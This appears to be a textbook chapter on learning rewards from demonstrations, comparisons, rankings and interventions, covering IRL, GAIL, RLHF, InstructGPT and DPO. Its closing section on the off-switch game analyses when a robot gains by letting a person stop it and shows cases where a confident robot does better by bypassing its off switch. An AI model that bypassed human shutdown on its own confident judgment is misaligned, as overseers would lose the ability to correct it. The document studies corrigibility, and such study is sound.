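All these methods test a guess about the reward by working out what someone with that reward would do, so they have to solve a planning problem for each guess. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation by making backward and forward passes over the map instead of listing every route. In the taxi test, they also considered only reasonably good routes.

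Ramachandran and Amir explore possible rewards by moving in small steps between similar ones. They keep the current best policy and update it only when a new reward makes another action better. Even so, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that ordinary Bayesian IRL may need to solve the planning problem thousands of times. It proposes searching over action values instead of rewards, which avoids the slow planning needed to compute action values from a reward. The reward for an action can then be found with one subtraction, as its value minus the discounted value of what follows.

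Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which avoids solving a full planning problem at every iteration. A neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. Training alternates between small updates to the discriminator and to the agent's own network. If the agent becomes a perfect imitator, the discriminator can't tell the two apart and outputs 0.5 for everything. Every action then earns the same reward, so GAIL produces a policy but no reward function that could train a new agent.

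Fu and colleagues (2018) changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it has the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

When the discriminator does no better than chance, $D=0.5$ and $\exp f$ equals the policy's probability for the action. The function $f$ therefore still distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The terms with $h$ have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can account for bonuses that don't affect which policy is best, leaving $g$ as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the outcomes of actions are deterministic, $g$ can recover the reward up to a constant, given a further technical condition on how the states connect.

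### When the demonstrator is the limit

A robot that matches an expert's features also matches the expert's performance, including the mistakes. Probabilistic IRL can do better if the mistakes are random. In the example where the owner cuts across the rug one time in ten, the learned penalty of 1.5 makes the detour the better route, so a robot that maximises the learned reward always takes it. Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. If the owner has never noticed a shorter way round, the learned reward will tend to penalise something about that route.

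A ranking of demonstrations shows which changes count as improvements, which a single demonstration cannot show. T-REX, Brown and colleagues' method for fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations, cuts the demonstrations into short pieces and compares them in pairs. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, it trains a reward network to give a higher total reward to the piece from the better-ranked demonstration. It solves no planning problem while learning the reward, so reinforcement learning has to run only once, at the end.

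Agents trained with T-REX on 12 ranked demonstrations per game outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the trained agent averaged 221. In Hero, the best demonstration scored over 13,000 and the agent scored zero. A ranking constrains the learned reward only over the range of skill in the demonstrations, so a network that ranks poor play correctly may still assign the wrong rewards to good play.

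People may also demonstrate what they can do instead of what they want. Suppose the owner minds wheels on the rug but drives straight over it because they can't steer well enough to go round. A robot that starts with equal belief in A and B, and assumes the owner could have taken any of the three options, lowers its belief in A to 26 percent. If it knew the owner couldn't manage the detour, it would compare driving over the rug only with staying put, and its belief in A would fall less, to 43 percent. The robot can correct for this by leaving whatever the person can't do out of the choice set, but it then needs a model of the person's abilities as well as their preferences.

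### Recovering rewards from expert text

Language model developers call behavioural cloning supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains a model to reproduce expert answers word by word. Expert answers often leave out the reasoning behind them, so the model has no reasoning to copy. IRL can infer a reward from the answers, and the model can then find its own reasoning by trial and error.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model to play two roles. As the policy, it works through a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and picks the one it takes to be the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic receives reward when it is right, and the policy when the critic is wrong. The mathematics resembles the maximum-entropy update because it raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the model's own.

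A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with a learned critic, solved 54 percent of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. It solved 41 percent after SFT and 58 percent after training with a program that checked its answers. On general mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.5 percent with the critic, compared with 49 percent for the best alternative without a checker and 66 percent with a checker. The gap between critic and checker is larger on these problems, probably because judging an answer can require solving the problem. The critic also helped with poetry, where no checker exists. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the expert's in 25 percent of comparisons, up from 6 percent after SFT.

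In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a separate judge, which sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the expert set. The judge can therefore be enlarged without enlarging the model it trains. On a coding version of the number puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to better results than an exact checker after 4,000 training steps, although the run with the learned reward was longer. SFT reached about 45 percent.

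A judge like this might learn only superficial signs of expert work, such as length or formatting. Bou and colleagues argue that these signs stop being useful once the model has copied them, which pushes the judge to learn deeper differences. Their results on arithmetic and chemical formulas support this, because a bare number or formula leaves little room for style. They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the U.S. National Institutes of Health, and human scientists found it harder to tell its abstracts from real ones than to tell those of leading language models from real ones. This shows that the model imitates real abstracts closely, but the science it proposes could still be poor.

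Critics trained this way share GAIL's weakness, since they could do no better than chance at telling a perfect imitator from the demonstrator. They can still be useful while the imitation is imperfect. When Cai and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41 to 54 percent.

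Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test more directly whether the learned reward is reusable. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from experts' written reasoning and answers. The critic's good examples are expert reasoning and any attempt by the model that reaches the expert's answer. Its bad examples are the model's other attempts and expert reasoning with errors inserted. Including expert and model text in both sets makes it harder for the critic to succeed by recognising the expert's style.

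R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the best setting for each. The results depended heavily on how often the critic gave a reward. On grade-school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, one model scored 86 percent when the critic gave a reward only at the end of each solution, compared with 70 percent after SFT. It scored only 38 percent when the critic gave a reward for every token, or piece of a word, because the critic's small errors added up to a noisy reward.

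The rewards were also useful outside the training run that produced them. Using them to choose among 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, though the largest gain, 17 points, was for the model that token-by-token scoring had damaged. Reward models trained on one dataset helped choose answers on the others in every combination tested. Some could also locate mistakes. After the researchers changed a single number or operator in a correct solution, the biggest drop in one model's reward was within one token of the change 66 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent by chance.

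Other researchers want rewards that people can read. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe each response with eight numbers, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics. A simple classifier learns which combinations distinguish expert responses from the model's own, and its score becomes the reward. They used this reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer adults and children differently. After SFT, the model's answers beat the original model's in 79 percent of decided comparisons, and further training on the learned reward raised this to 86 percent. When the training after SFT maximised helpfulness and harmlessness directly instead, the figure fell to 74 percent, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to balance the two. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote these demonstrations,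 and another language model judged the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from people.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as program code and revise it until it fits the expert's trajectories. A recovered reward is easier to adjust than a copied policy. *rePIRL* (2026) gives the example of an expert model that reasons at unnecessary length. A policy that copied it would be wordy too, but a developer could add a length penalty to the recovered reward.

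### Learning from video

Video of people at work is plentiful, but it doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to copy, so behavioural cloning can't use it directly. It can still be used to learn a reward function, which only has to measure progress. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) trains a model on first-person video to predict how points on an object should move at each step, and uses those predictions as a reward. Given 10 demonstrations, a robot improved at its task by practising on its own for an hour in the real world.

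*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a general reward model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. It uses the model's scores for policy-invariant reward shaping, so the robot's objective still comes from another source.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that a reward learned from video may also respond to visual distractions instead of the robot's progress. Its method, DiTaR, separates the changes that matter to the task from other movement in the video, then rewards the robot when the relevant changes follow the expected course. Robots trained this way did substantially better on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks than robots trained with earlier video-based rewards.

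## Pairwise comparisons and rankings

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Most people couldn't steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but they can tell which of two attempts came closer. In the rug example, which had only two possible reward functions, a single pick of the detour raised the probability that the owner minds wheels on the rug from 0.5 to 0.73. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of comparisons to train neural networks as a reward model while an agent learned from it.

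### The 2017 method in detail

1. The system cuts the agent's recorded behaviour into clips of one to two seconds. The clips in a pair usually start from different situations, because the method doesn't require a way to reset the robot or game to a chosen state.
2. A person watches both clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The system discards the "can't tell" answers.
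3. Three neural networks learn to predict the answers. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, so they tend to differ where evidence is thin. The system rescales their outputs and averages them to get the reward.
4. To choose the next questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Each network predicts the answers, and the person sees the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
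5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the averaged reward while the other steps continue.

The networks in step 3 minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards in segment $\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model, with a rationality coefficient of 1, turns the difference between two such sums into $\hat P$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip of a pair to the second. The loss over all the answers is

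$$L=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\Big[\mu\log\hat P+(1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)\Big]$$

The label $\mu$ is 1 if the person picked the first clip, 0 if they picked the second and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose a network gives the detour clip a total reward of 1 and the rug clip a total of 2. It predicts a 27 percent chance that the owner picks the detour, so if the owner picks it, the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the rewards in the detour clip and lowers those in the rug clip. Once the totals are 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13.

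People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, but the Bradley–Terry model gives such mistakes almost zero probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen, and replaced $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P+0.05$. If $\hat P$ is 0.999 for one clip and the person picks the other, this change reduces the loss from 6.9 to 3.0, so a single mistake affects training less.

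Step 5 is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the reward keeps changing. A policy that has settled into one way of moving may never try the behaviour that the updated reward favours. The researchers chose algorithms that cope well with changing rewards, and for the robots they adjusted a bonus that keeps the policy's actions varied. In Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that old answers wouldn't outweigh new ones.

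### Where learned rewards beat the true score

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were at least half as efficient as those from a program that knew the true reward, and at best equally efficient. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

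Human answers worked better than the program's on a robotics task in which a four-legged "ant" has to run. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this hint proved useful.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat those trained on the score with the same algorithm. The score-trained agents rarely discovered how to overtake by random exploration, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Even agents trained on the program's answers never matched score-trained ones in Space Invaders or Breakout. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

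The method also used 800 human comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the game Enduro to stay level with other cars. No reward function existed for either behaviour.

### Why comparisons became standard

A person comparing two clips doesn't have to keep a scoring scale steady from one day to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, the reward model also did much better when trained on comparisons than on the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers had limited each reward to a small range, neither kind of label was consistently better.

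A person can compare two attempts at a task without being able to do it. Comparisons were also cheap to collect in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

The drawback is that each answer reveals little. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and that the amount tends to shrink as the reward model improves. So 5,500 comparisons contain less than 700 bytes of information. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and that people needed some time to understand even a very short clip.

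### Ties, strength of preference and rankings

Allowing more answers is one way to get more out of each question. A third answer, "tie", raises the limit to 1.58 bits. Splitting the label evenly, as in the 2017 loss, pushes the two totals together, but the model still gives ties no probability of their own. The statisticians Rao and Kupper fixed this in 1967 by adding a threshold $\alpha$. If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $\mathrm{logistic}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, then

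$$P(\text{first})=\mathrm{logistic}(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second})=\mathrm{logistic}(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

and a tie has the remaining probability. With $\alpha=0.5$, people call a tie 24 percent of the time when the options are equally good, and 5 percent of the time when one is better by 3.

People can also report how strongly they prefer an option. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which teaches AI agents when to keep information private, trains a reward model to predict people's preferences on a scale from −2 to +2. One simple way to use strength is to subtract a margin $m$ from the difference in reward:

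$$L=-\log\mathrm{logistic}\left(\hat R(\sigma_{\text{better}})-\hat R(\sigma_{\text{worse}})-m\right)$$

Using a larger $m$ when a person chooses "much better" rather than "slightly better" pushes the two rewards further apart. But people may differ on what counts as "much better", so this brings back some of the problems with rating scales.

Rankings avoid that trouble. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on:

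$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\succ\dots\succ\tau_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp R(\tau_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp R(\tau_j)}$$

If the owner minds wheels on the rug, the detour returns 2, driving over the rug returns 1 and staying put returns 0. The owner then ranks them in that order with probability $0.67\times0.73=0.49$.

A ranking of nine options contains 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, then the first also beats the third, so nobody needs to be asked to compare them.

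### Choosing which pair to show

A system can also ask better questions. The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer $c$ should reduce uncertainty about the reward $R$:

$$I(c;R)=H\big(\mathbb{E}_R[P(c\mid R)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_R\big[H(P(c\mid R))\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) explains the two terms: a question is valuable when the system as a whole can't predict the answer, but each possible reward function predicts it confidently.

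Suppose the robot thinks its owner is as likely to mind the rug as not, and asks about the two routes. Overall, the two answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the favoured answer under each hypothesis has a probability of 73 percent, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty and a gain of 0.16 bits. With a coefficient of 3, the gain is 0.72 bits. If the robot shows the same clip twice, the two answers are equally likely under both hypotheses and the gain is zero.

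An older criterion, volume removal, selects questions whose answers should eliminate the most remaining reward functions. According to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, it can select a comparison of a clip with itself, because it counts that as an even split of the possibilities even though the answer gives no information.

The disagreement rule in the 2017 method is a rough substitute for information gain, and Christiano and colleagues reported that it performed worse than random questions on some tasks. The person also has to wait while the system works out the best next question, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes. Choosing questions in batches shortens the wait, but *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, notes that the system then needs more questions in total.

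More recent research also considers how people answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and adjusts the rationality coefficient for each question based on what it predicts the person will pay attention to.

### Do people compare summed rewards?

All these formulas need a number for how good a clip is, and nearly all methods use the sum of its rewards. Suppose the robot is on bare floor, four steps from the far side, and each step has a reward of −0.5. In one clip it rolls two steps towards the far side, and in another it rolls two steps away. Each clip's rewards sum to −1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time, but almost everyone would pick the first.

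Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much return it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ if the robot acts as well as possible from there. The start is worth $5-2=3$. The first clip ends two steps from the far side, in a state worth 4, so its regret is $3-(-1+4)=0$. The second ends six steps away, in a state worth 2, so its regret is $3-(-1+2)=2$. With negative regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88 percent of people will pick the first clip.

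When outcomes are random, the regret of each action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. This is a difference in expected returns, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They explained the reward function in dollars, showed people pairs of short routes and asked which was better. After removing participants who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57 percent (average loss 0.57), compared with 54 percent for summed reward (0.62) and 50 percent for guessing (0.69). The gap between the two models was small, but among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on where the routes started and ended, which summed reward can't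 explain.

The better model also needed fewer answers. With training sets of 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a van moving at random.

A more basic weakness of summed reward is that comparing two clips of equal length can't reveal whether every step's reward has risen by 1, because both totals rise by the same amount. Yet such a change can alter which behaviour is best. If a robot gets +0.5 per step instead of −0.5, it earns more by driving around forever than by arriving. Comparisons based on regret can reveal the change, because regret is measured against the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies if people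 judge by regret, but not always if they judge by summed reward. They suspect this weakness of summed reward is one reason researchers often make every episode the same length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they add up rewards. The model can then learn each action's advantage and treat it as a reward. When outcomes are predictable, the advantage is the true reward plus the change in $V^*$. This is potential-based shaping, so apart from the unknown constant, a perfect fit would still favour the right policy.

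The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in unfamiliar tasks. *SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that people understand how the current policy is likely to continue after the clip ends.

People's judgments also depend on what researchers tell them. The instructions in the 2017 study told raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw, which encourages them to add up rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed people's answers. Showing people each route's summed reward or regret, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their answers towards that measure. When people had to apply the training to a new game, only training in summed reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating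 regret, which is harder, had tired people out.

### InstructGPT

The dispute hardly matters for most language models. Raters compare complete answers and the reward model gives each answer a single score, so there are no rewards to add up across steps and no later state to consider.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used comparisons to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

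First, contractors wrote example answers, and supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained the fine-tuned model to write answers $y$ to prompts $x$ that maximise, on average,

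$$\hat R(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises answers that the new policy makes much more likely than the old model did, partly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. (The weight $\lambda$, which papers usually write as $\beta$, is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.)

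The researchers split each ranking into up to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because the same answers kept coming up. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward model for scientists' judgements of AI-generated hypotheses. Including pairs that followed from other pairs raised that model's training accuracy to nearly 90 percent but left its test accuracy below 60 percent.

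InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by contractors who had supplied its training data, and 70 percent of those made by other contractors. It therefore had little room to improve unless the contractors agreed with one another more often.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training on human preferences also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers largely corrected this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original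 training data. They note that the preferences were mostly those of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO takes a lot of compute, can be unstable, and has to generate new answers throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without PPO or a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as InstructGPT.

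1. For any reward $R$, the policy that maximises the objective takes the old model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

2. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

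$$R(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

4. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels.
5. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\mathrm{logistic}\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

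Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, to which the old model gives probabilities of 20 and 80 percent. The first answer's reward is 1 higher than the second's, and $\lambda=0.5$. The best policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^2$, which raises its probability to 65 percent. We can recover the difference in reward from the old and new probabilities, since $0.5\,[\log(0.65/0.2)-\log(0.35/0.8)]$ comes to 1.

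Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model's output could degenerate.

In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapted DPO to tied comparisons.

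### What DPO gives up

A model trained with DPO still has an implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that anyone with the model from both before and after training can calculate this reward for any answer, as in the two-answer example. But it can be less reliable than the reward from a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit one in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

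Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing, which means they had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement.

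An explicit reward model scores an answer using the language model's internal representation of it, which tends to capture meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact words, so raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability, and therefore the reward, of another wording with the same meaning.

The paraphrase test was deliberately simple, but explicit models also did better on paraphrased and translated answers in a larger test on general chat. When the subject changed instead, for example from chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a route-finding puzzle on a network, an implicit model identified the correct answer 99 percent of the time but could not produce any correct answers itself.

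Standard DPO also learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. A separate reward model can score new answers as the policy improves, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled.

### Labels from people and from AI systems

Projects in 2025 and 2026 collect far more comparisons than the early robotics experiments did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a final set of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a language model. It puts the cost of human labels at $2 to $5 per comparison, so even 100,000 pairs would cost at least $200,000. A language model acting as judge costs about a tenth as much and, by the guide's estimate, agrees with people 85 to 90 percent of the time.

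How often judges agree depends heavily on how different the two options are. In the summarising test by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about 85 percent of the time when one method was clearly worse, and about 70 percent of the time when the two were close. People agreed with one another at similar rates, 87 and 65 percent. GPT-4 also favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, until the researchers' prompt included conciseness as a criterion.

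Newer models still have trouble with close calls. *VA-Judger* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with sound. On 200 pairs of similar quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers therefore had people label all 9,146 hard pairs. They still used Gemini to write detailed assessments, but kept only the 4,436 that matched both the human choice and the reasons people gave for it.

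Some projects try to make AI labels more reliable by combining several judges. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had several language models vote on which of two stories was better and kept only the pairs with high agreement. This filtering removes inconsistent labels but not a bias that all the models share, and it probably discards many close calls.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to label the behaviour of AI agents, then had two people check a sample. It reports that the two people agreed with each other at 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures show that the task has fairly clear answers, but they don't measure how often the AI judges were right.

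*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that AI judges matched human preferences more often when they scored each answer separately than when they picked one of two. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

Developers can also combine human and AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as biased substitutes for human ones and corrects for the bias. This led to better-aligned models than simply mixing the two sets of labels.

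## Interruptions, takeovers and physical corrections

People rate and compare behaviour after it has happened, but they also step in while the robot is moving, usually to prevent something and often without meaning to teach. An owner who sees the robot heading for the rug can press stop, take the controls or push the robot sideways. The owner can also redraw the route on a map after the drive.

| What the person does | What the system observes | What it has to guess |
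|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot | The behaviour so far, the moment of the stop and the plan it cut short | What the person feared, and what they wanted instead |
| Takes over | The same, plus the actions the person took before handing back control | Whether those actions were good or just the best the person could manage in a hurry |
| Pushes the robot | The strength, direction and timing of the push | The whole path the person had in mind, and which effects of the push were accidental |
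| Edits the behaviour afterwards | The original and the edited version | Whether the person approved of the parts they left alone, or overlooked them |

### A stop as a choice between two futures

Jeon and colleagues read a press of the off switch as a preference for standing still over the robot's plan. Suppose the robot sets off straight across the room and the owner stops it after one step, before it reaches the rug. If standing still costs nothing, the halted drive has a return of −0.5. The full crossing would have returned 1 under hypothesis A, in which the owner minds wheels on the rug, and 3 under hypothesis B, in which the owner doesn't. With a rationality coefficient of $\beta=1$,

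$$P(\text{stop}\mid A)=\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+e^{1}}=0.18,\qquad P(\text{stop}\mid B)=\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+e^{3}}=0.03$$

If the robot started with equal belief in A and B, its belief in A rises to $0.18/(0.18+0.03)=0.86$.

Stopping is a mistake under both hypotheses, because even an owner who minds the rug gets more from a finished crossing than from a robot parked near the door. The stop looks like strong evidence for A only because the mistake is smaller under A. An owner who never made mistakes would press stop only if $-0.5\ge 3-2p$, where $p$ is the penalty for each rug step. That requires a penalty of at least 1.75, which is higher than the penalty under either hypothesis.

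The owner probably meant to send the robot another way. If the robot treats the press as a request for the detour, which returns 2, the calculation is the same as for a comparison of the two routes, and the robot's belief in A rises only to 0.73. Both readings also assume that the owner knew where the robot was going. An owner who pressed stop because the robot seemed about to hit a vase has revealed nothing about the rug. According to Larian and colleagues, stops narrow down the reward less than other types of feedback do, even when the readings are right.

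### The off-switch game

A robot can learn from being stopped only if it leaves its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to serve a person has a reason to leave the switch working. In the game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the person would value it. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

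Suppose a cleaning robot finds a pile of papers. The probability that they are rubbish is 0.6. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if they are tax records. The owner knows which they are.

| Robot's choice | Rubbish (0.6) | Tax records (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

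Waiting is best because the owner blocks the action only when it would do harm. A robot that ignored the owner and planned for the average reward would do nothing, since acting averages −2 and doing nothing gives 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot is also uncertain whether the action would help or harm.

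Waiting has this advantage only if the stop depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would give an average payoff between −2 and 0, which is no better than 0.

People fall somewhere between the perfect owner and the lightning. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10)+0.4e(-20)=6-14e$$

With 10 percent errors, this comes to 4.6. Above 43 percent it is negative, and the robot should switch itself off.

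The robot also gains less from waiting when it is more certain. If it is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, throwing them out is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect owner is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. With an owner who errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8.9, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confidently wrong would bypass the switch for the same reason.

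For a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the gain from waiting exactly:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{overruled})$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the decision depends on $U$. The robot gains from waiting when it is uncertain and the person is responsive. It loses when the person overrules a guess that was probably right. If random lightning made the decision instead, the slope would be zero and the robot would only lose by waiting.

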